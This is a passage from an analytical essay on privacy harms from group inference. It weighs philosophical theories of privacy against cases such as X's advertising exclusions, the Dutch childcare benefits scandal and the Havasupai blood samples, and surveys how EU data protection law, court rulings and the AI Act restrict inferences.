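If an inference can violate a person's privacy even when the evidence came from other people, those people might share the blame. Munch and Mainz examine this possibility in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies* with an example about identical twins. Peter takes a genetic test, learns that he has an inherited risk of heart disease and posts the result on social media. His brother Carl is furious, because he took a similar test years ago and told nobody, knowing that his result would reveal Peter's. Peter thinks he is free to publish facts about himself, but Carl thinks these facts belonged to both of them.

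Munch and Mainz don't take sides between the brothers. They argue that even if Carl is right, the same reasoning doesn't extend to most other sharing, because people can have a duty only if they can find out what it requires. In another example, Miles tells a friend that his brother has been behaving strangely, taking care not to mention anything medical. The friend happens to have read many medical journals and works out what is wrong with the brother. Miles had no way to foresee this, whereas Peter could foresee what his own sharing might reveal, since it is common knowledge that identical twins share their genes. The members of the supermarket's diabetes club are in Miles's position, because they couldn't have known that their foot cream purchases would help expose Hanna.

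Munch and Mainz add an argument from fairness. If the club members had to answer for everything a company could infer about strangers from what they shared, Hanna should have to accept whatever it could infer about her from what she shared. She would then give up her privacy over her diabetes by using her loyalty card, though she couldn't have foreseen that either. They hold that sharing facts about yourself doesn't generally wrong third parties, and that it doesn't waive any right you may have against inferences. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Mainz's earlier article, in which giving up privacy over some information also means giving it up over whatever follows from it. The two positions are consistent only if there is no right against inferences.

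Public knowledge can change, and someone who has read about Target's pregnancy score has some idea of what a loyalty scheme might do. Munch and Mainz accept that knowingly supplying data for a harmful system may be wrong, but they class it as contributing to another party's wrongdoing, not as violating privacy. They also grant that contributors might acquire duties if companies clearly explained what they planned to infer about other people.

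Peter's post alone is enough to expose Carl, whereas Hanna's score would have been almost exactly the same if one of the club's members had stayed away. So it makes more sense to look for responsibility in the company that combines the data, or in the public that could regulate it. Munch and Mainz mention both as possibilities.

### Can a group have privacy?

Another response is to protect the privacy of groups. *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017), an edited collection, explores the idea that a group can have a privacy interest beyond those of its members. Floridi, a philosopher of information, has compared people online to sardines that may each think the net is meant for them, when the fisherman is after the shoal. For example, an army could use anonymous phone records to find where a persecuted minority has gathered, without identifying any individual.

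The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argues that even groups that only an algorithm has put together, such as dog owners in Wales aged 38 to 40 who exercise regularly, should have a limited right over how companies create and use their profiles. Unlike members of a persecuted minority, the people in such a group may not know it exists. Mittelstadt relies on Floridi's view that information about people is part of what makes them who they are, so adding to someone's profile without consent interferes with their identity, even if the addition is accurate and causes no harm. Members of an algorithmic group share part of a profile, so if one of them defaults on a loan, the software may raise the estimated risk for all the others. Mittelstadt would weigh the group's right against individual privacy and the benefits of the analysis.

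The obvious objection is that these groups can't exercise a right, because their members don't know they belong, have never met and may belong to a different group next week. They can't complain, choose a representative or consent as a group.

Defenders can reply that having a right doesn't depend on being able to claim it. According to the interest theory of rights, a right exists to protect an important interest, and infants have rights that parents and courts enforce for them. A regulator could do the same for people who buy foot cream. But a guardian has one child's welfare to consider, whereas some foot-cream buyers may welcome an invitation to a health check and others may be appalled by it. The buyers as a group also probably have no interest that isn't simply an interest of some of them.

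Mühlhoff doesn't have to show that a list of strangers can be wronged, because he treats the individual as the one wronged. Predictive privacy doesn't depend on whether the software sorts people into groups. But he wants enforcement to be collective. European law lets individuals ask a company for access to their data, and to have it corrected or deleted. He would let affected groups and the wider community exercise such rights together, though someone would still have to decide who speaks for the community.

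### Unfairness or unjust relations

Some writers agree that people like Hanna have a complaint but think privacy is the wrong name for it. In a 2013 essay, Dwork and the legal scholar Deirdre Mulligan argued that much of the unease about profiling concerns how systems classify people. Giving people more control over their data won't correct a biased classification, and publishing the algorithm may not either, because few people could find the bias in it. They recommended asking whether the system treats people fairly.

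An objection based on fairness has the advantage of covering wrong guesses as well as right ones, but unfairness can't be the whole complaint. If a supermarket predicted every customer's most likely illness with equal accuracy and printed it on their receipt, they would all have reason to object, even though the supermarket had treated them alike.

Salomé Viljoen locates the problem in horizontal data relations, which link people who share characteristics, rather than in vertical ones between a person and a data collector. Companies value data about one person largely because it helps them predict and influence others with the same characteristics. Collecting it therefore creates relations among people that none of them can refuse alone. Viljoen asks whether those relations are just, or whether they help some people exploit or dominate others. She proposes democratic control over the purposes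 for which institutions collect and use data, and is sceptical of giving individuals more control over their data or paying them for it.

Her approach explains why the same pattern can be welcome in a public health programme and oppressive when an employer uses it. It offers less to someone whose objection is personal. If a fair vote approved the supermarket's scoring, Hanna would have had a vote like any other citizen, but she might still think her diabetes was private.

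### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives more weight to that feeling. She holds that every social setting has norms about how information should flow, and that a flow which breaks those norms violates privacy. Munch and Mainz give the example of friends, who tell each other intimate things without losing any privacy because both expect the information to stay between them. If one of them posts it online, that breaks the norm.

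Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is and on what terms it is shared. When Hanna tells her doctor about her diabetes in confidence, all five fit the norms of medicine. If the doctor tells the parents of Hanna's pupils, the flow is wrong because the recipient and the terms have changed, even though the fact is the same.

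Inference complicates this scheme because nobody sends the supermarket a diagnosis. The software infers information about Hanna's health from the list of groceries she provides. One solution is to treat the score itself as health information and ask whether a shop is a proper recipient. This works only if health remains a meaningful category, which helps to explain why Engelmann and Nissenbaum resist the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything".

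Norms can also change to permit practices that once violated them. If shops profile their customers for long enough, customers may come to expect it. Nissenbaum therefore judges a practice by whether it serves the purposes and values of its setting, rather than by custom alone. Critics can use this test to object to a well-established practice, but people may disagree about what a supermarket's purposes are.

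### One score and three uses

Suppose the supermarket uses Hanna's score in three ways without telling her. It prints a coupon for sugar-free sweets on her receipt. It sells the score to a life insurer, which raises her premium. It passes the score to a local clinic, which offers her a free eye examination because diabetes can damage eyesight. None of these writers discusses this case, so the table applies their principles to it.

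| Approach | What it would forbid | What it could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Mainz's Inference Principle | Nothing on privacy grounds, unless the shop obtained the data illegitimately, for example by deception | Calculating the score; selling it might be wrong for other reasons |
| Mühlhoff's predictive privacy | Calculating the score in secret for uses that could lead to unequal treatment | A prediction that Hanna knows about and accepts |
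| Munch's comparison with X-rays | Calculating the score, if it exposes her to the same dangers as searching her bag | A score too uncertain or too well guarded to put her at risk |
| Mittelstadt's group privacy | Creating a "probably diabetic" profile without regard to the people in it | The clinic's offer, if its benefits outweigh their interest in the profile |
| Dwork and Mulligan's fairness | The higher premium, if it is unfair to people with the score | The coupon and the clinic's offer |
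| Viljoen's data relations | The sale, if the insurer profits at the expense of people who are already disadvantaged | The clinic's offer, under democratic control |
| Nissenbaum's contextual integrity | The sale, and any coupon that reveals her illness to others at the till | The clinic's offer, if it serves the purposes of health care and stays confidential |

Every approach except Mainz's gives Hanna at least a possible complaint about the sale, and even Mainz could object to it on other grounds. The approaches disagree more about the clinic. Under Mühlhoff's definition, the clinic would violate people's privacy if it used secret predictions to offer an examination to some people and not others, even if it meant well. Viljoen could defend the same offer as a good use of what people's data reveals about one another.

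It also matters in practice whether Hanna's complaint is about privacy or fairness. She can normally waive her right to privacy, so the supermarket could answer a privacy complaint by getting her informed consent to the score. Her consent would not make the premium fair to another customer who has the same score but doesn't have diabetes.

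## Who is harmed, by correct inferences and by wrong ones?

If the supermarket sells its diabetes scores to an insurer, Hanna, who is ill, may pay more, and so may a healthy customer with the same 40% score. Both suffer inferential harm, which is harm caused by someone drawing or acting on an inference, whether the inference is right or wrong. The table lists five ways this can happen.

| Mechanism | Example for a customer with a 40% score | Whom it can hurt |
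|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A coupon for glucose tablets reveals the illness to the family | People who have diabetes |
| False attribution | An employer treats a healthy applicant as ill | People who don't have diabetes |
| Exclusion | An insurer raises the premium for everyone with the score | Both |
| Manipulation | A company advertises a useless cure when the customer seems worried | Both |
| Fear of profiling | A customer avoids looking up symptoms | Both, and people with no score at all |

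Exposure is the hardest of these to document. A man whose family learns from advertisements that he is gay would have to tell more people to complain, so the lack of cases doesn't show that exposure is rare. Duhigg reported that Target's test mailings upset some women, but the story of the teenager's father has little support. Studies showing that language models can infer people's secrets measure how often the guesses are right, not what happens to those people afterwards, so they are evidence only of potential harm.

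### Whom advertisers on X excluded

Exclusion is easier to study on X than on Facebook or Instagram, because X publishes some of the keywords that advertisers use to choose their audiences. *When Personal Becomes Profitable* (Bouchaud, 2025), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, examined ads that X showed in Europe between September 2023 and May 2025. X didn't provide bulk access to its records, so Bouchaud selected advertisers by hand, and the results can't show how common the practices are.

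Advertisers on X can hide an ad from anyone who has posted a particular word or interacted with a post containing it. X's rules forbid advertisers to use keywords to target people by sensitive categories, but Bouchaud found many keyword lists that came close to doing so.

| Advertiser | Some of the excluded words | Times X showed the ads |
|---|---|---|
| Dell, Germany | The AfD party, "lesbian" (in German) | 98.3 million |
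| TotalEnergies, France | Green politicians, Greenpeace, "kosher" | 86.3 million |
| Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund | "Jews", "gay", the antidepressant sertraline | 62.7 million |
| McDonald's France | A trade union branch, "suicidal" | 59.3 million |
| BP, Germany | "Transgender", the gay dating app Grindr, "Sunni" | 31.9 million |
| European Commission's home affairs department | "Christian", "Brexit", Marine Le Pen | 2.2 million |

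The last column shows the number of times X displayed the ads to people who were still eligible. Nobody has published how many people the lists excluded or what those people lost.

Dell's exclusion list for France included insulin and metformin, which both treat diabetes. If Hanna had liked a post about insulin, she would not have seen those ads, and neither would a pharmacist who had liked the same post. AI Forensics writes in its online summary that Dell "targeted" people with interests in medications, but the full report lists these words as exclusions.

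X's setting excludes the person as well as the subject, so a user who had posted about depression would miss the ad even while reading about football. Dell may have had no interest in anyone's health, and the companies may only have wanted to keep their brands away from upsetting subjects. Dell's French list also included ibuprofen, and Netflix excluded words such as "bomb" and "soldier" when promoting a comedy about politics. Several companies used almost identical lists, which Bouchaud suggests may have come from shared advertising agencies.

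For a computer company's ads, the loss is probably small. The Commission's ads were more serious because they promoted a proposed law that could have given authorities access to encrypted chats. The Commission excluded people who had engaged with Eurosceptic politicians or Christianity, which reduced the chance that some likely opponents would see its case. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, found in December 2024 that the Commission had illegally used sensitive data about people's political views. The decision does not show how many people missed the ads or whether the exclusion affected the debate.

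Keyword exclusion relies mostly on what each user has done. X also offers "follower look-alikes", which are a plainer form of group inference. The advertiser names an account, and X finds people with interests similar to those of its followers. The French energy company EDF aimed an ad at people who resembled the followers of Greta Thunberg and of France's Green party. The organizers of an official public debate about a new nuclear reactor aimed one at people who resembled the followers of newspapers, government departments and several politicians. X showed these two ads 8.9 million times.

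X's public records listed only ordinary keywords for the two ads, such as "nuclear reactor", and did not show the group inference. Bouchaud discovered the look-alike settings because volunteers had downloaded their own data from X and shared it.

### Who pays for a score

An invented example shows how a score can change what people pay. An insurer covers 1,000 people, 50 of whom have diabetes, and each of those 50 costs it $3,000 a year more than the others. Because it can't tell who they are, it adds $150 a year to everyone's premium. It then buys the supermarket's scores. Fifty of the insurer's customers score 40%, and 20 of them have diabetes. The other 30 people with diabetes are among the remaining 950 customers.

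| Customers | Extra premium without scores | Extra premium with scores |
|---|---|---|
| 30 healthy people with a 40% score | $150 | $1,200 |
| 20 people with diabetes and a 40% score | $150 | $1,200 |
| The other 950 | $150 | About $95 |

The scores are calibrated and the insurer collects the same total, but 30 healthy people now pay $1,050 more each because of an illness they don't have. The 20 people with diabetes also pay more than before, though less than the $3,000 the insurer would charge each of them if it knew. To avoid the increase, the healthy customers could take a blood test to prove they don't have diabetes. If all 30 did so, the insurer would know that the remaining 20 were ill and could charge them the full $3,000.

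It is hard to find out how many companies set prices from such inferences. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, published early results from a study of six firms that supply pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The staff describe tools that group shoppers by traits the shoppers have stated or the software has inferred (FTC, 2025). A shop could show more expensive baby thermometers first to shoppers it has profiled as new parents. If a shopper chose fast delivery for infant formula, the shop could infer that they were a rushed parent who cared less about price. A pharmacy could withhold a discount from regular customers because it expects them to buy anyway. People who rarely shop there would gain, because the pharmacy would offer them the discount.

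Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in its announcement that retailers "frequently use people's personal information to set targeted, tailored prices". The staff's evidence was weaker than her claim. The law firm BCLP's *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) points out that the staff discuss only hypothetical uses. Some of the firms in the study also disputed that companies used their tools to set individual prices. Ferguson, a commissioner who voted against publishing the results, objected that the study had not yet identified definite effects on prices.

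Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, has started his own inquiry. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies, including Uber, Delta, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices. The inquiry also covers the pay of gig workers, such as delivery drivers. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Ferguson wants to know whether companies work out the lowest pay an individual worker will accept. The companies have 45 days to respond, and the orders don't accuse them of breaking the law. So far, the FTC's work shows that companies have the means to set prices using personal data, but not how much anyone has overpaid.

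In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. She alleged that Earnest's model scored applicants partly by how often former students of their college defaulted on loans, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Under such a model, an applicant who had never missed a payment could get a worse score because others from the same college had defaulted. The case ended without a trial, so no court tested the allegation.

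For hiring, the tests of Facebook's lookalike tools measured who saw job ads, but not who missed out on a job as a result.

### When an institution acts on a wrong guess

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much damage a false suspicion can do. The tax authority used a model trained on past applications to choose which claims staff would check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. That December, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly for using nationality in the model.

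The harm in this case was severe, but the model caused only part of it. It selected people for scrutiny, and strict repayment rules turned small mistakes in their paperwork into large debts. With more lenient rules, an unnecessary check might have taken a family only an hour.

Wrong guesses also affect some groups more than others. For example, the language model that read people's ChatGPT histories mistook far more women for men than men for women. Nobody acted on those guesses, so the study did not measure whether the errors caused unequal harm.

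### Discrimination against people who resemble a group

Equality laws usually list the characteristics they protect, such as ethnicity, sex and religion. An advertiser accused of discrimination might reply that it never used anyone's ethnicity, only their interest in a certain kind of music. Wachter (2019), in *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising*, proposes answering this defence with the concept of discrimination by association, which means treating someone significantly worse because of their connection with a protected group, whether or not they belong to it.

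Suppose a straight woman doesn't see a landlord's ad because most of her friends are gay and the software has grouped her with them. She misses the same offer as a gay woman in that group. Under Wachter's proposal, both could complain. The gay woman wouldn't have to reveal her orientation, and the straight woman could reveal hers without losing her case. The proposal therefore covers both correct and incorrect inferences, and a court wouldn't have to decide whether the software was right about either woman.

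The main difficulty is proof, because neither woman knows about the flat she didn't see, and only the platform can check how it selected the audience.

The proposal also works only if the software's group is connected with one the law protects. In a later article, *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter considers groups with no such connection, including dog owners, video gamers and "sad teens". The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI creates unintuitive and unconventional groups to make life changing decisions* adds users of the Safari browser and "fast scrollers", who move quickly down a page. If a lender found that fast scrollers repay less often, it might charge them more. They may share no ethnicity, religion or sex, so in most cases equality law would not help them.

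The law protects ethnicity partly because people can't change it. Wachter argues that membership of an algorithmic group can be just as fixed in practice. A loan applicant could learn to scroll more slowly, but only if she knew that the lender measured her scrolling speed, and the lender might use a different habit next month. So she can't improve her chances the way she could by paying off a debt.

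This is a good account of why such treatment feels unfair, but it may apply too broadly. A hospital's risk model also puts patients in groups that they can't see or leave, and few would object if it found their cancer earlier. Something else has to distinguish the lender from the hospital, such as whether the decision takes something away from the person. A strange criterion may also help some applicants whom a lender would otherwise reject for having no credit history. The scrollers and Safari users are illustrations rather than findings from an audit of real lenders, so they show a gap in protection but not how many people it affects.

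### Using an inference to put pressure on someone

An inference can also help a company choose when and how to persuade someone. The FTC staff imagine a visitor to a betting site who stays on the homepage longer than expected, or moves the cursor towards the button that closes the tab. The site treats this as hesitation and displays popular sporting events to encourage a bet. The visitor might only have gone to answer the door, but the site loses almost nothing if it guesses wrong. This mainly harms visitors who really are hesitating, especially people who are trying to stop gambling.

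In *Can inferred insecurity about physical traits be regulated as sensitive data?*, Foong describes a similar risk on social media. If someone pauses on videos about surgery and often uses face-slimming filters, a platform might infer that they are unhappy with their nose and show them ads for cosmetic surgeons. Foong compares this with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which built psychological profiles from Facebook Likes. The existence of those profiles doesn't prove that they changed anyone's vote, and Foong documents no case of a platform pushing someone into surgery. The gambling and surgery examples both establish a motive and a method, but neither includes measured harm.

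### The Havasupai blood samples

Some inferences harm a group even if no one applies them to a particular member. A dispute over blood samples from the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people in the Grand Canyon, shows how this can happen without AI.

In 1989 members of the Havasupai tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University whom they trusted, why diabetes was becoming more common among them. He brought in Therese Markow, a geneticist who also wanted to study schizophrenia. The tribal council approved research on diabetes. About 100 members gave blood in 1990 and signed a form that allowed researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". *Genetic Research among the Havasupai* (Sterling 2011) notes that most of them had not finished high school and many spoke English as a second language. They believed they were helping to fight diabetes.

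The researchers didn't find the genetic link to diabetes that others had found in another tribe. But researchers at the university then used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding, alcoholism and the Havasupai's migration from Asia. In 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai woman, learned about this work at a doctoral dissertation presentation.

Sterling accepts that the published data may have been accurate, but the studies were still harmful. The account of migration from Asia contradicted the Havasupai tribe's beliefs about its origins. Many members also regarded mental illness as shameful, and a study linking the tribe with schizophrenia could affect how outsiders saw any of them.

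That included people who had never given blood. Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* puts the number of donors at roughly 100 between 1990 and 1994, while *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* puts it at about 400. Even by the higher figure, about 250 members had not given blood or signed a consent form.

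Sterling thinks clearer consent forms would have avoided the dispute, because the donors would probably have refused to take part in the schizophrenia research. That may be true of these donors, but clearer forms wouldn't protect a tribe whose members disagreed about taking part. If 60 people had understood the form and signed it, the paper would still have been about the Havasupai. Removing the donors' names wouldn't have helped either. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data*, an article on a widely shared collection of DNA samples, warns that research can stigmatize a group if the samples still carry the group's name.

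The tribal council could refuse on behalf of everyone, including people who gave no blood, so its approval was a better safeguard than 100 signatures. But this safeguard works only if researchers return to the council when they want to study something else.

Members of the tribe sued, alleging cultural harm, group harm and harm to their dignity. In April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 of them (Mello and Wolf 2010, *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*). It also returned the samples and offered scholarships and help finding money for a clinic. Markow continued to defend the research, pointing out that a federal judge had dismissed several claims, including one for lack of informed consent. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the studies had harmed the tribe as a group.

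The effect on trust is better documented. Sterling writes that some tribes still refused to work with the university after the settlement. In *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, a survey of Navajo people about their nation's moratorium on such studies, some respondents wanted to keep the moratorium because they feared misuse, while others thought that ending it would benefit the Navajo. People who stay out of research because they fear misuse may avoid that harm but suffer another, since doctors will know less about illnesses in their community.

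It is harder to say how often research harms groups in this way. *Thought leader perspectives on benefits and harms in precision medicine research* reports interviews with experts on medical studies that use genetic and other personal data. Many of the experts who expected group harm mentioned the Havasupai. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because so many of them were thinking of the same case.

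### Who benefits from group inference

Group inference can also help people who contributed nothing to it. Sterling says research with communities helped establish how common it is for Ashkenazi Jews to carry variants of the BRCA1 gene that raise the risk of breast cancer. A doctor who knows this can offer a genetic test to a Jewish patient who took no part in the research and has no family history of the disease. The patient is free to decline the test.

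Medical risk scores apply the same reasoning to many details at once. In the earlier screening example, a clinic that tested only the 1,140 people the model flagged would find 80% of the ill people with about a ninth of the tests needed to test everyone. The 980 healthy people who were flagged would have an unnecessary appointment and perhaps a worrying week. The 40 ill people the model missed would be worse off only if the clinic told them they had nothing to worry about, or stopped offering them tests they would otherwise have had.

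Banks use similar methods to detect fraud. If a payment resembles those that thieves have made with other customers' cards, the bank can block it and message the customer. The customer can usually correct a false alarm within a minute. Dutch parents whom the tax authority wrongly suspected could not correct the mistake so easily.

People with few records of their own may have the most to gain from such inferences. If someone arrives at a hospital unconscious and alone, doctors have to start with what is usually wrong with people of that age who have the same symptoms. The lenders that Blumenstock and Kohli describe use phone records to assess people with no credit history, whom a bank might otherwise turn away. These borrowers may also find it hardest to challenge a bad score, and a loan they can't repay will leave them worse off.

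## What does the law already restrict?

In the European Union, a supermarket needs a legal justification to collect data from its diabetes club and another to give Hanna a score, but it may not need one to keep the model it builds in between. The GDPR applies only to personal data, which is information relating to a person who has been or could be identified. A finding that people who buy foot cream often have diabetes doesn't relate to any particular person. Several American states also restrict inferences, mostly once a company has linked them to a person.

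### Following one diabetes score

| Step | What the supermarket does | Does the GDPR apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Records what club members buy and that they have diabetes | Yes |
| Holding the model | Keeps a rule that turns purchases into a probability of diabetes | Only if the model could realistically reveal something about an identifiable member |
| Applying the model | Gives Hanna a score of 40% | Yes |

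Health is one of the "special categories" of data that companies may not process without an exception, such as the person's explicit consent. The others include ethnicity, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The supermarket can't avoid this rule by promising to anonymize the club's records. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which national privacy regulators agree on how to apply the GDPR, treats anonymizing as a use of personal data in its own right. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a company needs a legal basis to anonymize data and should tell people that the anonymized data will fall outside the GDPR. But the supermarket owes these duties to the club's members, so it doesn't owe them to Hanna, who isn't a member.

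Hanna gains rights when the supermarket scores her. Her loyalty card identifies her, so her purchases and her score are personal data. In 2017 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam paper were the trainee's personal data, although they were someone else's opinion. The supermarket therefore needs a legal basis for the score and has to show it to Hanna if she asks for her data. It couldn't avoid these duties by leaving out her name. The EDPB counts people as identified if a company can distinguish them from others and treat them differently, and gives the example of an advertising firm that recognizes web browsers without knowing who uses them.

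### When the model falls outside the law

According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB's draft guidelines were open for comment until 30 October 2026. The draft offers three tests of whether data is anonymous: nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to another dataset, or draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from it. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data, and couldn't have come from general knowledge or data about the population at large.

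Group inference passes this test almost by definition. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank has anonymized records of old loans, which show that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. The bank applies this pattern to an applicant who was never in the records and concludes that she is a high risk. That conclusion is her personal data, but the inference isn't "meaningful" in the EDPB's sense, so the loan records can still count as anonymous.

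If a company can't trace how an inference arose, the EDPB suggests removing the person's record and trying the inference again. If it works equally well without the record, it didn't come from that person's data. Differential privacy relies on a similar comparison, and neither protects people outside the dataset from inferences based on other people's data. Removing one contributor barely changed the supermarket's estimate of depression, so a model that contained only such estimates would pass the EDPB's test.

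The EDPB's phrase "population at large" favors the bank, which may be the only one that has its loan records and knows the pattern in them. Jayaraman and Evans found that a trained model can help an attacker who has too little data to learn a pattern alone. The EDPB's test doesn't count that advantage as long as it doesn't depend on the target's own record.

However, a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. The EDPB said in a December 2024 opinion that for a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting training data from it, or obtaining that data through ordinary questions, must be insignificant. A language model that had memorized Hanna's forum post would not meet this standard. The diabetes model described earlier almost certainly would, because it consists of only a constant and three weights.

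Under the same opinion, a developer's unlawful collection of data doesn't make later uses of the model unlawful if the finished model is truly anonymous. Regulators could fine the supermarket for tricking club members into revealing their diagnoses, but another shop that obtained the model could still use it if that shop had a legal basis for processing its own customers' data.

A large release of search data shows how this could work in practice. Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, requires Google to share search records with rivals, including developers of chatbots that search the web. In July 2026 the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU laws, specified how Google's parent company must anonymize the records. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to find 98,501 real people in a sample.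 They found about 93 of them (0.094%), at a cost of roughly €105 each, and judged the risk insignificant. They also noted that the Commission's measures don't explicitly cover inferences. But even if the EDPB's test were fully applied, a rival could learn how people with an illness tend to search, then look for the same habits among its own users.

### Data that reveals a secret indirectly

The GDPR's special categories would offer little protection if a company could store a proxy for the protected data instead. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in August 2022, in a case about a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. One director refused to file a declaration.

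A partner's name usually indicates whether someone is in a same-sex relationship. The court ruled that data is sensitive if people can work out a sensitive fact from it by "comparison or deduction", as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Publishing partners' names therefore needed the same justification as publishing people's sexual orientation.

This is closer to deducing Hanna's diabetes from her insulin pump than to group inference, but lawyers quickly saw that the reasoning could extend to statistical profiles. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* warns that deleting sensitive fields from a database may not be enough, because companies also have to check for proxies and inferences. On that view, Facebook would not have settled the legal question by removing gender and religion from its lookalike tool.

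In July 2023 the court applied the idea to online tracking. Germany's competition authority had ordered Meta to stop combining people's Facebook accounts, without their consent, with data about their visits to other websites and apps. The court ruled that recording a visit to, for example, a gay dating site and linking it to the visitor's account can count as processing sensitive data, whether or not Meta wants to know the visitor's orientation. It also ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set.

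How far the rulings extend is uncertain. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* reads them as meaning that "the mere possibility" of inferring a protected characteristic is enough. Taken literally, that would make most shopping records sensitive even before anyone had inferred anything from them, since groceries can hint at illness, religion and ethnicity. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* also says the practical implications could be significant. If nearly all data were sensitive, shops would need explicit consent for routine bookkeeping, and regulators would probably stop enforcing the rule strictly.

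Under a narrower reading, the classification of data would depend on whether a company has the means to draw the inference and whether its use of the data makes the inference likely. Hanna's receipt would then become health data when the supermarket ran it through a model that predicts diabetes, but not while the accounts department held it.

### Does a weak or wrong guess count?

The court said in the Meta case that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct. It went further in October 2024, in a dispute between two German pharmacists, one of whom sold medicines through Amazon. Customers had to give their names and order details for products that needed no prescription, and some were presumably buying for a relative. The court held that the orders were still health data, because it was enough that the medicines were probably for the customer.

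It did not give a minimum probability, and any fixed number would produce odd results. If the law covered only inferences that are more likely than not to be right, it would exclude Hanna's 40% score, even though that score means she is eight times as likely as average to have diabetes. But in a town where 55% of people are Christian, it would cover a guess with 60% confidence that someone is Christian, which adds almost nothing to the base rate.

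In one case of group inference, the Austrian postal service used an algorithm to estimate Austrians' political leanings from social and demographic characteristics, so that parties could choose whom to send leaflets to. One man learned that it had assigned him a strong affinity with a particular party. He had not consented to this, and said that the label offended him and damaged his trust in the company. He sought €1,000 in compensation. In May 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a person seeking compensation under the GDPR must show damage as well as a violation, but that the damage need not reach any particular level of seriousness.

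A person can also ask a company to correct inaccurate data, but this right is hard to apply to probabilities. A customer with a 40% diabetes score could object that she doesn't have diabetes. The supermarket could answer that the score is accurate, since most customers with that score don't have diabetes. To get a more accurate score, she would have to give the supermarket her medical results.

The EDPB does set a rough threshold for a different purpose, testing whether a dataset is anonymous. It asks whether a technique gives someone enough confidence to treat a person differently. In its example, a method correctly infers one employee's salary, but nobody can tell which employee it got right, so the inference doesn't meet the threshold. The supermarket can't rely on this reasoning because it knows whose score it has calculated.

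### Credit scores as decisions

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on German credit scoring, an ordinary form of group inference. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, scores people on the assumption that they will behave as others with similar characteristics have in the past. A woman who could not get a loan after SCHUFA rated her poorly asked how it had reached her score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how scoring works but kept the weight of each factor secret.

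The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made entirely by a computer if the effects are legal or similarly serious. SCHUFA argued that it made no decision and only supplied a score to the bank. But the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so if the court had accepted this argument, nobody would have had to explain the refusal. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

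Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. When they rest on a contract or consent, the company must let the person dispute the result and request a human review. Decisions based on sensitive data require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

If the supermarket sold Hanna's diabetes score to a life insurer that based her premium largely on it, the supermarket itself might be making an automated decision. Sending her a coupon for sugar-free sweets would probably not affect her seriously enough for the restriction to apply. The argument that the supermarket made the decision would also be weaker if the insurer's staff considered other evidence, though their review would offer little protection if they approved every score.

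A February 2025 ruling strengthened the right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court said the credit agency had to explain, in understandable terms, which of her data it had used and how. A formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the agency claims the details are a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh its interest against hers.

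These rulings help people challenge a score they know about, but they don't forbid judging someone by what similar people have done. A good explanation of a score may only confirm that it was made this way.

### Inferences and uses that EU law bans

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans certain inferences. Its original bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, bans some uses of inferences. Its advertising rules have applied to all but small platforms since February 2024.

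| Law | What it bans | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Using faces, voices or other biometric data to infer an individual's race, politics, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Health, some police uses, and inferences from other data |
| AI Act | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| AI Act | Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone | Tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
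| Digital Services Act | Platforms showing adverts based on profiling that uses special categories of data | Coupons and other adverts outside online platforms |
| Digital Services Act | Platforms showing adverts based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors | Users whose age the platform doesn't know |

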